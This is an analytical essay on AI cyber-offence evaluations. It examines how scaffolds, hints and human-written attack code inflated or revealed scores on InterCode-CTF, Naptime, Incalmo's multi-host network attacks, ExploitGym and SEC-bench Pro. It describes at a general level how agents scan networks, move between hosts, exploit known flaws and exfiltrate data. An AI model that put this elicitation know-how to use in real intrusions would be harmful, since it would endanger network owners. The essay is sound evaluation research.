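Whether a description counts as human help depends on what evaluators claim the agent can do. If they claim it can exploit known flaws, the description is a fair part of the test, because real attackers have it too. Software makers publish descriptions along with fixes, but many organisations take weeks to install the fixes. In a 2026 post on known flaws, Anthropic notes that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the fix, and that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of the 25 flaws in a 2020 analysis. An agent that exploited published flaws faster would be dangerous even if it never found a new one, and a test without the description would understate that danger.

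Web search is fair for the same claim, since attackers can also use it. This weakens Rohlf's objection to the title of Fang and colleagues' paper, but doesn't settle how much the agent adds. If an attack is public and only a few lines long, many attackers could use it without GPT-4. Fang and colleagues estimate that a successful attack costs $8.80 with their agent and $25 with a human expert, but they assume that the expert needs half an hour. An expert may need far less time for a flaw with a published exploit.

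The claim that an agent can write an attack from a description is narrower, and a published exploit would count as human help. To test it, evaluators would have to block searches or use flaws with no public exploit. They could still supply information that leaves the agent to write the attack. *ExploitGym*, for example, provides an input that triggers the flaw.

Describing the vulnerability to an agent gives away most of the answer if the test is meant to show that the agent can find flaws. Pointing it to a well-chosen function or hinting at the kind of mistake can give away nearly as much, even in a test its designers call zero-day. The test should make the agent choose where to look and should count false alarms against it, because an attacker or defender would have to sort through them. By this standard, the first GPT-4 study supports a claim of one flaw in 15, with a scaffold that was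 poor at exploring. The 87% success rate is evidence about known flaws, and it remains unclear how many of those attacks GPT-4 worked out for itself.

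## General improvements or fitting to the test: the InterCode-CTF scores

The effect of most scaffolds is harder to analyze than that of a prompt with a one-paragraph vulnerability description, because a team builds a scaffold through many small changes over weeks while watching the scores. InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level tasks from the picoCTF competition, is a well-documented example. The best published score rose from 40% in 2023 to 95% by the end of 2024. Either the early testers missed ability that the models already had, or the later ones fitted their agents to the tasks.

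### From 40 tasks to 81

In *Language Agents as Hackers* (2023), Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a short prompt, a command line and ten turns per task. It solved 40 of the 100 tasks, all within four turns. Half of the solved tasks were in the "general skills" category, and GPT-4 solved only 4 of the 19 cryptography tasks. When its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same command with small adjustments. Yang and colleagues concluded that models had some basic security knowledge but could not carry out multi-step tasks without further help. The tasks were not hard for people, since the researchers who prepared them solved each one in 3.5 minutes on average.

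Google DeepMind reported in March 2024 that its Gemini 1.0 model had solved 24 of 81 tasks. In September, the EnIGMA paper reported that its hacking agent had solved 72 of 100. The agent's main novelty was its interactive tools, which stay open between commands, as a debugger does. Its set-up for attacking compiled programs also included worked demonstrations, which Wang and colleagues removed before running the agent on CyberGym.

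In December 2024, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported a score of 81 out of 85 on InterCode-CTF. Its paper, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024), argues that a strong score doesn't require interactive tools and that earlier studies had missed much of what the models could do.

The four percentages are not directly comparable. Palisade left out 15 tasks. Twelve needed internet resources that were no longer available, two needed the agent to see images, and one had an answer that no longer matched the website it came from. The original agent would score 47% on the remaining 85 tasks if they included all 40 of its successes. EnIGMA would score 85% on the same assumption, with only nine fewer tasks solved than Palisade's agent. Turtayev and colleagues say that DeepMind dropped the same 15 tasks and seven more. That would leave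 78 tasks, but they give DeepMind's total as 81, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The models also differed, and Palisade's agent had five attempts at each task.

### What Palisade changed

Turtayev and colleagues started from the original agent design, which gave the model ten turns and showed it only its last five commands and their results, with each result cut to 500 characters. With one attempt per task, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 tasks, while GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, solved only 26. With ten attempts, GPT-4 solved 53 and GPT-4o solved 43.

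The researchers then read the logs and tried to remove the obstacles they found:

- They let the agent see its full history, with up to 3,500 characters of each result.
- They raised the limit to 12 turns, because agents had often found a flag too late to submit it.
- They turned on structured output, a feature that makes GPT-4o reply in a fixed format. This helped it write valid commands and submit flags in the right form.
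- They moved the agent to Kali Linux and installed about two dozen tools and packages that the model had tried to use.
- They added RsaCtfTool, a public program that tries known attacks on weak keys for RSA, a common type of encryption.

Next they compared workflows. A ReAct loop with GPT-4o solved 83% of the tasks within ten turns. For the final version, they raised the limit to 30 turns and had o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, write a plan before turn 12. They also tried a tree search, in which the agent tested five commands at a time and kept the two most promising results. It did no better.

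The final agent solved 81 tasks within five attempts. It still solved 79 when GPT-4o wrote the plans instead of o1-preview. That was 36 more than the 43 GPT-4o had solved in the original scaffold, with half as many attempts. Evaluators who had used only the original scaffold would also have concluded that GPT-4o was worse at hacking than GPT-4.

Yang and colleagues may also have misjudged why GPT-4 failed. They took its lack of success after the fourth turn as a sign that it struggled to change its approach. But if the original scaffold gave the agent only 500 characters of each result, the agent may often have missed the line it needed.

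### Removing one change at a time

Turtayev and colleagues then altered the final agent in seven ways, one at a time.

| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No added packages | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No structured output | 73 |
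| GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, instead of GPT-4o | 71 |

No single technique explains the score. Without its planning step or its added packages, the agent still solved 92% of the tasks. Some of the smaller losses may be due to chance. If the agent had an even chance of solving each of ten borderline tasks, out of the 85, within five attempts, two runs of the same agent would typically differ by about two tasks. The losses from removing structured output and from using the smaller model are too large for this variation to explain.

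When the researchers removed the five scaffold features (packages, planning, the longer time limit, extra turns and structured output) one at a time, the losses totaled 21 tasks. The final agent had solved 38 more tasks than GPT-4o did in the original scaffold with ten attempts. The losses therefore added up to less than the whole gain, whereas in AgentFlow they added up to more. One reason for the shortfall may be that Palisade's changes could partly replace one another. For example, an agent with five attempts has less need of a good plan, because it can recover from a bad one by starting again.

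Another reason is that the ablations don't test the fuller history, the custom instructions or the ReAct loop, which Turtayev and colleagues consider their most important improvement. They also allow five attempts at each task throughout, so they don't show how many of the 81 tasks the agent would have solved on its first try.

The result for the added packages may be too favourable to the model, because Palisade's agent may have been able to download missing tools during the test. In one run it fetched data from a website, so it had internet access. In an example from the original study, GPT-4 tried to install a forensics toolkit by itself. A stricter ablation would block such downloads.

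### Simple changes, but the same 85 tasks

Most of Palisade's changes add no knowledge of hacking. A longer history, more turns and a fixed reply format would also help an agent that books flights. Many of the failures Palisade fixed would count as spurious under METR's rules, such as finding the flag but running out of turns before submitting it. Of the scaffold features Palisade tried removing, structured output made the biggest difference, and it affects only the format of the model's replies. This supports the view that GPT-4o could already solve most of these tasks and that the original scaffold hindered it.

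It is less clear whether the added tools are general improvements or fitting to the test. RsaCtfTool can perform the decisive step in some cryptography tasks, much like the purpose-built command in the encrypted-note example. But it is free to download, many human contestants use it, and it was not written for this benchmark. If the ablation is roughly right, the added packages together account for about three tasks.

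On the other hand, Palisade revised its agent over several weeks using the same 85 tasks it used for the final score. The researchers chose packages based on what the agent had tried to use on those tasks, and they built the tree search for the ones it still couldn't solve. They describe no held-out set. They could have set some tasks aside, as researchers at Princeton later did with the same benchmark in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025).

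Fitting and selection probably explain only a small part of the 36-task gain. Choosing the best of a few similar designs can add a few tasks by luck, as in the earlier example of the 20 scaffolds, but not dozens. The main uncertainty is the custom instructions, because they are the most likely place for advice about particular tasks and there is no ablation for them. Palisade has published its code, so other researchers could run the agent without these instructions.

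A score of 95% on these tasks is still weak evidence of how the agent would do on new ones. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) describes CTFAgent, an agent that attempted the 2024 picoCTF competition, which comes from the same organisers as the InterCode tasks. It solved 19 of 46 challenges, ranking in the top 23.6% of teams. This result is a reason not to expect 95% in the next competition, but it doesn't measure how far Palisade's score would fall, because CTFAgent is a different agent and the newer challenges may be harder.

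Scores are much lower on harder collections. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), EnIGMA solved only 13.5% of the NYU CTF Bench, compared with its 72% on InterCode-CTF. The ability Palisade revealed was therefore mostly the ability to solve easy problems. Turtayev and colleagues partly accept this, since they claim only that models have passed the high-school level, and they recommend harder tests. Researchers still use InterCode-CTF for weaker systems, such as the small, locally run models in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026).

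### Signs of memorised answers

The models may also have seen the tasks in training, which would inflate the scores. Turtayev and colleagues suspected this because their results were much better than earlier ones, and because an agent running on GPT-3.5 sometimes submitted flags from unrelated tasks when it was stuck.

To test this, they asked the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks. It got nine right, seven of them within two turns. The researchers think those seven tasks were simply easy. Even if the model had memorised all nine answers, the final agent would still have solved at least 72 of the other 76 tasks, or 95%.

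In another incident, which is harder to dismiss, an agent working on task 16 visited a web address that belonged to task 54 and returned task 54's flag. It is hard to see how the model knew the address unless its training data included task 54. Turtayev and colleagues conclude that the data probably contained part of the benchmark, but they still believe most of the improvement was genuine. Their test could detect only memorised flags, so it would miss a model that remembered the method from a published solution and applied it correctly.

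Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, tested memorisation differently. They rewrote the programs supplied with 14 InterCode tasks and two Cybench tasks without changing their behaviour, then ran nine newer models in a simple ReAct loop. The success rate was 98.0% on the original tasks and 97.3% after the researchers renamed the variables and functions. It fell to 64.0% when they added useless code and misleading comments, and to 28.4% when they used a separate program to scramble the code.

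The rewritten programs still did the same thing, so the flags presumably stayed the same. A model that recited flags from memory would have done equally well on every version. The large drop therefore suggests that these models were reading the code rather than recalling the answers. The researchers chose tasks that models could already solve, so the 98.0% is not a score for the whole benchmark. Three of the InterCode tasks required little more than running the supplied file, and Honarvar and colleagues recommend dropping them from future tests.

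Such easy tasks also weaken the claim that a recovered flag demonstrates hacking. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, used language models to check the records of 1,435 attempts by six recent models on four benchmarks. For the median model on InterCode-CTF, only 64% of the recovered flags came after a real attack on the target. The rest included flags the agent could read without attacking anything and flags it worked out by reasoning alone. Security researchers judged a tenth of the cases without seeing the language models' verdicts and agreed with most of them.

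Memorisation was a minor problem compared with exposed flags. Across all four benchmarks, the agents recalled or looked up 17 of the 1,056 flags they recovered, while another 151 were exposed. In one of the clearest cases of recall, on InterCode-CTF, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it needed, described the challenge as "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. Exposed flags would have inflated the 2023 score too, so they probably explain little of the rise from 40% to 95%.

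### Project Naptime

Six months before Palisade's study, Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, obtained a similar result on a different benchmark. *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could exploit flaws in short programs, most of them randomly generated so that no model could have memorised the answers. Most models failed to fully solve the tests. Project Zero's Glazunov and Brand (2024) thought the test was unrealistically hard, because the model received a whole source file and had to reply at once with an input that would trigger the flaw, without using tools or writing out its reasoning.

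Their own scaffold, Naptime, gives the model four tools. A code browser shows the source of any function and where the program uses it. A Python interpreter does calculations and builds complex inputs. A debugger runs the program and lets the model inspect it at chosen points. The last tool reports a finding, and the scaffold then automatically checks whether the attack worked. Each attempt could last up to 16 steps, and the score for each test was the best that any attempt reached.

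The headline scores rose from 5% to 100% on buffer overflows, in which the input must overrun a block of memory, and from 24% to 76% on a wider set of memory errors. Both comparisons mix several changes. The original scores came from single attempts, while the new ones allowed up to 20. The 24% also came from a different model. GPT-4 Turbo, which reached 76% with Naptime, had originally scored 16%. Glazunov and Brand reran the original prompt with more attempts, which allows a fairer comparison.

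| Test, all with GPT-4 Turbo | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Memory errors, with better crash detection | 32% | 42% | 36% | 76% |
| Memory errors, after removing an easy shortcut | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

On buffer overflows, the scaffold clearly accounted for most of the score, which rose from 2% to 71% with a single attempt. The result for memory errors is much weaker. Better crash detection alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 16% to 32%, and with one attempt Naptime added only four points to that. Its advantage appeared mainly over many attempts. Some of the programs also crashed whenever they read an unexpected character, which made them much easier to solve than the designers intended. After Glazunov and Brand removed this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's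 best score fell from 76% to 55%.

Fitting is less of a concern here than in Palisade's study. Project Zero had been working on Naptime since mid-2023, and *CyberSecEval 2* came out in April 2024, so the team had probably settled much of the design before it saw the tests. Glazunov and Brand also say they did not search extensively for the best settings. The tools did not solve the tasks by themselves either, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 20 attempts on buffer overflows, scored 21% with Naptime and 19% without it. The scaffold seems to have helped only models already good enough to use it.

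One change to the prompt is harder to classify. The original instructions did not state that full marks required exploiting a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the score of Google's smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on buffer overflows rose from 26% to as much as 72%. The sentence contains no hacking technique, and it seems fair to tell a model the goal of the test. But it also reveals that the program has a flaw, which someone searching real software would not know.

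Glazunov and Brand themselves warn that solving isolated puzzles is very different from security research, where much of the work is deciding where to look. Better evidence came later that year from Naptime's successor, Big Sleep. Willison (2024) relays Project Zero's report that the system, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a previously unreported flaw in the database program SQLite. As with AgentFlow's finds in Chrome, fitting can't explain this result. But it was a single find, and Project Zero had designed Big Sleep mainly to look for variants of known flaws, a much narrower search.

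## When human-written code carries out the attack steps

Naptime's tools gave the model information and somewhere to run its code, but the model still had to work out each attack. The scaffold does much more in Incalmo, a system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic introduced in 2025. The model decides what to attack next, and mostly human-written code then carries out the attack.

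Incalmo attacks networks of many computers, in which an intruder has to break into one machine, find something useful there and use it to reach the next. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*, tested it on MHBench, a set of emulated networks they built. The first versions of their study used ten networks, and a later one used 40, each with 22 to 50 computers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the model, Incalmo succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks, compared with 3 for the same model with a command line and an expert-written prompt.

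The model was the same in both tests, so the scaffold must account for the difference. It may have given Claude Sonnet 4 a reliable way to carry out an attack that the model could already plan. Or people may have written the part that the model could not do into the scaffold and left the model the easy part.

### How Incalmo divides the work

The model chooses among five high-level tasks, which Singer and colleagues based on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

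| Task | What the model chooses | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Scan a network | Where to scan from and what to scan | Runs the scan and records the hosts and services it finds |
| Move to another host | The starting host and the target | Looks up possible ways in and uses a stored exploit or stolen credentials |
| Gain higher privileges | The host | Uses a known exploit |
| Find information | The host | Searches likely folders for data and credentials |
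| Exfiltrate (steal) data | The host that holds it | Works out a route off the network and sends the data along it |

Two services support these tasks. One stores a record of the network and updates it after every scan or break-in. The other, the attack-graph service, searches that record for paths from the hosts the attacker already controls to a chosen target. The model can query both services, and the task code also relies on them.

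Before a run, the model receives a general goal, a 147-line reference guide to Incalmo and a range of network addresses. It then writes short Python functions that either request information or order one or more tasks. A function can contain a loop, so the model can order the same task on many hosts at once.

One of the networks is modeled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. It has two vulnerable web servers and 48 databases, and a file on one of the servers contains credentials for all the databases. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.5 requested a list of the hosts it controlled, scanned the addresses it had received and found the two servers. It then ordered an attack on one server and a search of its files, and Incalmo's search code found the credentials. In the best result, a model using Incalmo stole the data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes.

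The model made sensible choices in this run, but the code did a lot of work to carry out each one. When the model ordered a move to a new host, the code decided which method would work there. When the model orders the theft of data, the code may have to send the data through several machines and choose a suitable connection for each stage. The code therefore does some of the planning as well as the execution. The designers also did some planning in advance when they decided that an attack consists of these five tasks.

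### Why the plain agent failed

Singer and colleagues wrote the expert prompt in the comparison with a specialist at a leading AI company, but it contains very little expertise. It has only a description of the model as a skilled hacker, the goal, an explanation of the command line, and instructions to go step by step and recover from errors. The baseline is therefore close to a plain agent. It is a good test of what the model does without help, but general improvements of the kind METR allows might have raised the score of 3.

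In the ten-network study, two other baselines had more obvious handicaps. One used the prompt from CyberSecEval 3, a successor to the benchmark Project Zero criticised. The prompt told the model to look for flaws in Windows, but MHBench had no Windows machines. The other was PentestGPT, which suggests commands for a person to type. If it gave only general advice, the researchers asked once for a specific command and ended the trial if they didn't get one, which METR would probably call a spurious failure.

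No model fully succeeded in any of the ten networks with these baselines. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, which stole 11 of 25 files in one network when given the expert-written prompt.

To find out why, Singer and colleagues wrote out a successful attack on each of two networks by hand and compared the models' commands with these attacks. They counted a command as irrelevant if it was part of neither their own attack nor another route to the goal. In the later version of the study, 47 to 90% of the plain agent's commands were irrelevant, and it carried out 6 to 41% of its tasks incorrectly. It therefore seems to have struggled both to plan an attack and to carry out the steps.

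This is a harsh way to judge planning, though. Guessing passwords counts as irrelevant if the network has no guessable passwords, but an attacker can't know that before trying. A skilled human tester would also produce many irrelevant commands.

Errors in execution can also look like errors in planning. The models often ran a network scan with the wrong settings, and the scan then reported no flaws. A model that relies on that result will look for something else, and its next commands will probably be irrelevant. In an earlier version of the analysis, the models issued 235 commands that were both relevant and correct, but 229 of them were scans that only found hosts. Because the models so rarely got past this first stage, the analysis provides little evidence about whether they could have planned the rest. Giving the plain agent one tool wrapper, for the scan, would be a simple way to test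 this.

### Taking Incalmo apart

Singer and colleagues ran several ablations on the original ten networks, with models older than Claude Sonnet 4. For their main results, they gave each model five attempts at each network and counted the best one.

The first ablation replaced the five tasks with 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file or running one particular exploit. The models could still use the stored picture of the network and the attack-graph service, but none of the nine reached a goal in any network.

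This is surprising because the models still had ready-made exploits and a service that showed them where to go. They had lost the code that links the small actions together. They could plan an attack made up of a few large steps, but not when they had to assemble the same steps from smaller pieces. This counts against the idea that they could already plan a network attack and only needed someone to write the exploits.

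The 19 actions may also have been a bad scaffold. Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking stole 11 files with an ordinary command line but none with the 19 actions. Limiting it to a fixed list apparently hurt its performance more than the ready-made exploits helped.

The second ablation kept the five tasks but stopped the model from querying the two services. The number of networks in which the model fully or partly succeeded fell by one to five, depending on the model. The task code still used the services, so the ablation measures only how much the model gained from querying them itself.

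For the third ablation, the researchers replaced the coded task agents with language models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the plan, and other copies of it carried out the tasks, with up to ten exchanges per task. When the researchers replaced all the coded agents, the system reached no goals in any of three networks. When they replaced only one kind of agent, the result depended on which kind. For example, the system still reached some goals in all three networks when the model had to write its own exploits for moving between hosts and code carried out the other tasks.

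Singer and colleagues say that the model showed promise at four of the five tasks, all except finding information on a host. They also argue that the model-based agents pose little risk because they perform poorly. Both descriptions can be fair, since an agent that is fairly good at each step can be very bad at a whole attack.

The same model can look capable or incapable depending on how many of the attack tasks coded agents carry out. Suppose that stealing from the first Equifax database takes six tasks in a row: scan, move to a web server, search it, move to a database, search that and exfiltrate the data. Assume that a model-based agent completes each task half the time, that coded agents never fail, and that nobody retries a failed task. If models carry out all six tasks, the chance of success would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, and the chance of at least one success in five attempts would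 be about 8%. If models carry out only the two moves and coded agents do the rest, the chance would be 25% on one attempt and about 76% over five.

The failure with all the agents replaced therefore shows that the model could not do the steps reliably enough in sequence, though it might sometimes have managed any one of them. Human-written code contributed a lot by supplying that reliability.

Singer and colleagues also compared small models using Incalmo with larger models working without it. Between them, the three small models (Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2 Flash) reached every goal in five of the ten networks, while the three larger models did not do so in any. In one network, Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo stole all 25 files, while the larger Sonnet 3.5 without it stole one. The researchers conclude that Incalmo's abstractions and services matter more than model size.

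That comparison changes the model and the scaffold together, so it can't show how much size matters once a model has Incalmo. But the small models fully succeeded in five networks and at least partly in nine, the same totals as the whole group of models. The larger models added nothing to these totals, so the planning that Incalmo left to the model was probably not very hard.

The totals are crude because they count a network if any model succeeded there at least once in five attempts. Full success was rarely reliable. Only Haiku 3.5 achieved it in all five attempts at any network, and the next best, Gemini 1.5 Pro, achieved it in four out of five. On the Equifax network, four of the six models in the main comparison stole all the data, and the other two stole only some.

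The choice of model made a clearer difference in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026). It compared two models as attackers on eight MHBench scenarios, in sessions of up to an hour, and only Claude Opus 4.6 could sustain an attack. Some of the scenarios were much smaller than the original networks, including a six-host Equifax network, so a small network was evidently not enough for every model to succeed.

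### A planner that is not a language model

Replacing the model in Incalmo with a simple script that uses the same five tasks would directly measure what the model contributes. Singer and colleagues report no such test. They did run Caldera, a rule-based tool that imitates attackers without a language model, and it failed. Caldera's failure is the main evidence that the model supplied planning that older automation lacked.

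But Caldera differs from Incalmo in its actions as well as its planner, because it doesn't use Incalmo's five tasks. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) explains that to prepare an attack with tools like Caldera, someone has to write code for each type of scan and exploit, and the result may fail in a network with a different layout. Caldera could therefore have failed because of its planning, its stock of exploits or its poor fit to these networks.

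| Planner | What carries out the steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The same model, with a command line | 3 of 40 networks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Incalmo's task agents | 37 of 40 networks |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Other copies of the model | No goals in 3 networks |
| Caldera's rules | Caldera's own actions | Failed |
| A simple script | Incalmo's task agents | No result |

Such a script would not be hard to write. Perry, a system for testing decoys and other traps for intruders, has the same lead researcher as Incalmo and a very similar design, with high-level actions, a stored picture of the network and an attack-graph service. An early Incalmo prompt even told the model that it was using Perry. But Perry's attackers are state machines, so a person has written the phases of the attack and the rules for moving between them. One of them repeats the Equifax breach by taking over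 the web servers, looking for credentials, using them and stealing the data.

According to *Perry*, users can write such an attacker once and run it unchanged in different networks. Incalmo's high-level actions hide the details of each network layout from the planner, so they may account for much of the model's ability to handle dozens of different layouts. That ability is one of the best arguments for the model's contribution. Perry's actions also made the code for an attacker 17 to 27 times shorter, which suggests that once the actions exist, the remaining strategy can be short enough for a person to write in advance. Perry's experiments are about defences, so they are only indirect evidence of how a script would score on MHBench.

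There is reason to think a script would do quite well. It could scan from every host it controls, attack every host that the attack-graph service lists as reachable, search each one, steal whatever it finds and repeat until nothing new turns up. The models often stopped after reaching one goal, even though the attack-graph service could have shown them more, and a script would avoid that mistake. In the one network of the original ten where every model failed, success required a second scan from inside the network, which no model ran. This script would have run it automatically. Haiku 3.5 once wasted 35 minutes by breaking into all 15 web servers twice, which a script could avoid by keeping a list of finished hosts.

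MHBench also suits a script because much of its complexity comes from repetition. Singer and colleagues count 246 states in the Equifax attack, but most of them must come from repeating a few steps on 48 databases. In the simplest chain network, each of the 25 hosts requires the same four steps. No defenders are watching, so the attacker can try everything, and failed attempts waste only time.

A language model might have an advantage over a script where trying everything would take too long or set off an alarm, or where a document contains an unusual clue that no rule anticipated. But in MHBench, trying everything neither takes too long nor sets off an alarm, and Incalmo's search code does most of the reading. If a script also succeeded in about 37 networks, Claude Sonnet 4 would account for little of Incalmo's score, but if the script succeeded in 10, it would be reasonable to credit the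 model's planning with most of the rest.

### Networks and flaws the team knew in advance

The same team built the networks, studied how models failed in them and designed Incalmo to prevent those failures. The two networks in the failure analysis, the Equifax copy and a chain of 25 hosts, also count towards the score. Both are among the ten networks that the team first made by hand and kept when it expanded the benchmark to 40. So the team had already tested versions of Incalmo on at least a quarter of the networks. It added the other 30 later, so it could not have fitted the original design to them, but it could have revised Incalmo with them in mind.

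A new layout doesn't necessarily contain new flaws. If a host has a flaw for which Incalmo's movement agent has no exploit, the attack on it fails. Singer and colleagues planned to limit the exploit library in the public release to the flaws in MHBench, to make it less useful to criminals. This is sensible, but it also means the library matches the test. The same people also wrote the code that searches for credentials and placed the credentials in the networks.

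Anthropic's summary of the study, *cyber toolkits*, acknowledges that the researchers built some of Incalmo's tools for these scenarios and that an attacker would need new ones to threaten real networks. The 37 successes are therefore much better evidence that a model using Incalmo can handle new arrangements of familiar flaws than that it can break into an unfamiliar network. A stronger test would use networks whose flaws an outside group had chosen without seeing the exploit library. Singer and colleagues suggest letting a language model write any missing exploits, which would test the model's own skill more directly.

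They also suggest using held-out tests in future, mainly because models may learn the published networks during training. Held-out networks with the same flaws would also expose prompts and scaffolds fitted to the published networks, but not human-written code that carries out attack steps for the model.

The standard of success is another reason for caution. In the ten-network study, models with Incalmo reached some of the goals in nine networks but all the goals in only five. The later figure of 37 out of 40 is closer to the first rate, so it probably includes partial successes. Stealing some of a company's databases is still a serious breach, but it requires less persistence than stealing all of them.

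### What "autonomous" means here

News reports drew seemingly opposite conclusions from the study because they used different standards of autonomy. SecurityInfoWatch's *Carnegie Mellon Study Finds LLMs Capable of Autonomous Cyberattack Execution* (2025) reported that language models can plan and execute sophisticated attacks without human intervention. Campus Technology's *Research* (2025) reported that the models are still far from executing real attacks unless they have a new abstraction layer.

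By the first standard, an attack is autonomous if nobody intervenes during the run. Incalmo meets this standard, but so would the simple script, and Singer and colleagues describe some rule-based attack tools as fully autonomous. The standard applies to the whole agent, so meeting it doesn't show that the model was responsible for any particular step.

Anthropic says that the models succeeded with "minimal hand-holding", on the grounds that the prompts only introduced Incalmo, the scenario and the goal. It also says that the model carried out the attacks autonomously. The description of the prompts is fair, but in the standard set-up Incalmo's human-written code carried out the individual steps. The prompts alone therefore don't show the human help that was built into the tools.

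The second standard is that the model must work out and perform the attack itself, using only general tools such as a command line. Claude Sonnet 4 met this standard in 3 of the 40 networks, and the 37 successes with Incalmo don't count towards it. The figure of 3 is a lower bound, since the researchers made only a light effort to elicit the model's best performance in the baseline test. Newer models have since completed long simulated network attacks.

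Incalmo fits best between these standards. The model chose the order of the tasks and their targets without help, and human-written code turned each choice into a working attack. The model therefore supplied planning, but some of the planning was in the code and in the choice of tasks. For the older models, it is largely true that people removed the part the models could not do, since those models failed when they had to carry out every task. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap between 3 and 37 shows that the model needed more than a command line and a short prompt, but it doesn't show which parts of Incalmo were necessary.

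## Whether hand-built scaffolds still help as models improve

Claude Sonnet 4, which needed Incalmo to get through most of its test networks, came out in 2025, and several stronger models have followed it. If scaffolds mainly compensate for what a model does badly, the advantage of a hand-built scaffold over a plain agent should shrink as models improve. A reminder to check every result, for example, helps only if the model would otherwise skip some checks.

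If this is right, the dispute about evaluators' engineering will matter less each year, because plain agents will show nearly everything a model can do. Otherwise, tests with plain agents will keep missing much of what a well-equipped attacker could do with the same model.

### How to test the prediction

Let s(m, h) be the success rate of model m in scaffold h. The advantage of a specialised scaffold with that model is

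A(m) = s(m, specialised) − s(m, plain)

The prediction is that A is smaller for a new model than for an old one. To test this, evaluators need to run both an old and a new model in both a plain and a specialised scaffold, with the same tasks, time limits and token limits for all four combinations. An example with invented figures shows why they need all four.

| Model | Plain agent | Specialised scaffold | Advantage |
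|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| New model, if the advantage shrinks | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| New model, if the advantage lasts | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

The plain agent's score rises from 20% to 60% in both cases, so an evaluator who runs only plain agents can't tell the two cases apart. The new model in a plain scaffold also beats the old model in a specialised one in both cases. This doesn't show that the specialised scaffold is obsolete, because it still adds 30 points in the last row.

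The advantage can also seem to shrink because the test has become too easy. If the new model scored 90% in the plain scaffold and 97% in the specialised one, the advantage would be only seven points. But the specialised scaffold would have prevented 70% of the plain agent's failures, compared with 37.5% for the old model. To avoid this ambiguity, evaluators need tasks that are still hard for the new model.

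The result also depends on the age of the specialised scaffold. Engineers usually design a scaffold around the failures of current models, so it may do little for a later model or even hinder it. That would show only that this scaffold is out of date. A team that put the same effort into a scaffold for the later model might still gain a lot, and the elicitation gap depends on what such a team could achieve.

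Small tests are unlikely to settle the question. With 40 tasks and success rates near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The change in the scaffold's advantage combines four scores, so if they are independent, its standard error is about 16 points, and the advantage would have to shrink by about 31 points for the change to be statistically significant. With 898 tasks, a drop of about 6.5 points would be enough. Using the same tasks in all four sets of runs reduces the noise somewhat, because differences in task difficulty partly cancel out.

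### General coding agents on real software

The most impressive recent results come from general coding agents. In *ExploitGym*, each of the 898 tasks gives the agent a program's source code, a description of a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must use these to build an attack that runs unauthorised code and retrieves a flag. Ordinary programs and libraries account for 520 tasks, V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, for 185, and the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, for 193.

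Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 tasks in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 produced 120 in Codex. Each model had one two-hour attempt per task. The researchers switched off the standard defences that make such attacks harder. When they turned these back on and reran the successful tasks, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the researchers access through programmes for approved security work, which turn off the filters that normally block such requests. Ordinary customers could not have run this test. GPT-5.5 produced no exploits with OpenAI's default filters on. Anthropic also helped run the tests of its own models, and Mythos Preview was the only model with an additional file of instructions.

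*SEC-bench Pro* is harder in one respect, because the agent has to find an input that triggers the flaw instead of receiving one. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 344 flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and Firefox's JavaScript engine. They ran unmodified coding agents with their default tools and a limit of 90 minutes per task.

| Test | Scaffold | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
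| ExploitGym, 898 tasks | Codex | GPT-5.4: 54 | GPT-5.5: 120 |
| ExploitGym, 898 tasks | Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6: 15 | Claude Mythos Preview: 157 |
| ExploitGym, 898 tasks | Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6: 15 | Claude Opus 4.7: 7 |
| SEC-bench Pro, 344 tasks | Codex | GPT-5.4: 134 | GPT-5.5: 201 |

In each row, both models used the same scaffold, so most of the difference must come from the models. On SEC-bench Pro, GPT-5.5 also used fewer tokens per task than GPT-5.4 on all three targets. These results show that current models can do serious offensive work without a scaffold built for hacking. Two years earlier, Project Zero had to build Naptime before GPT-4 Turbo could reliably exploit flaws in short artificial programs.

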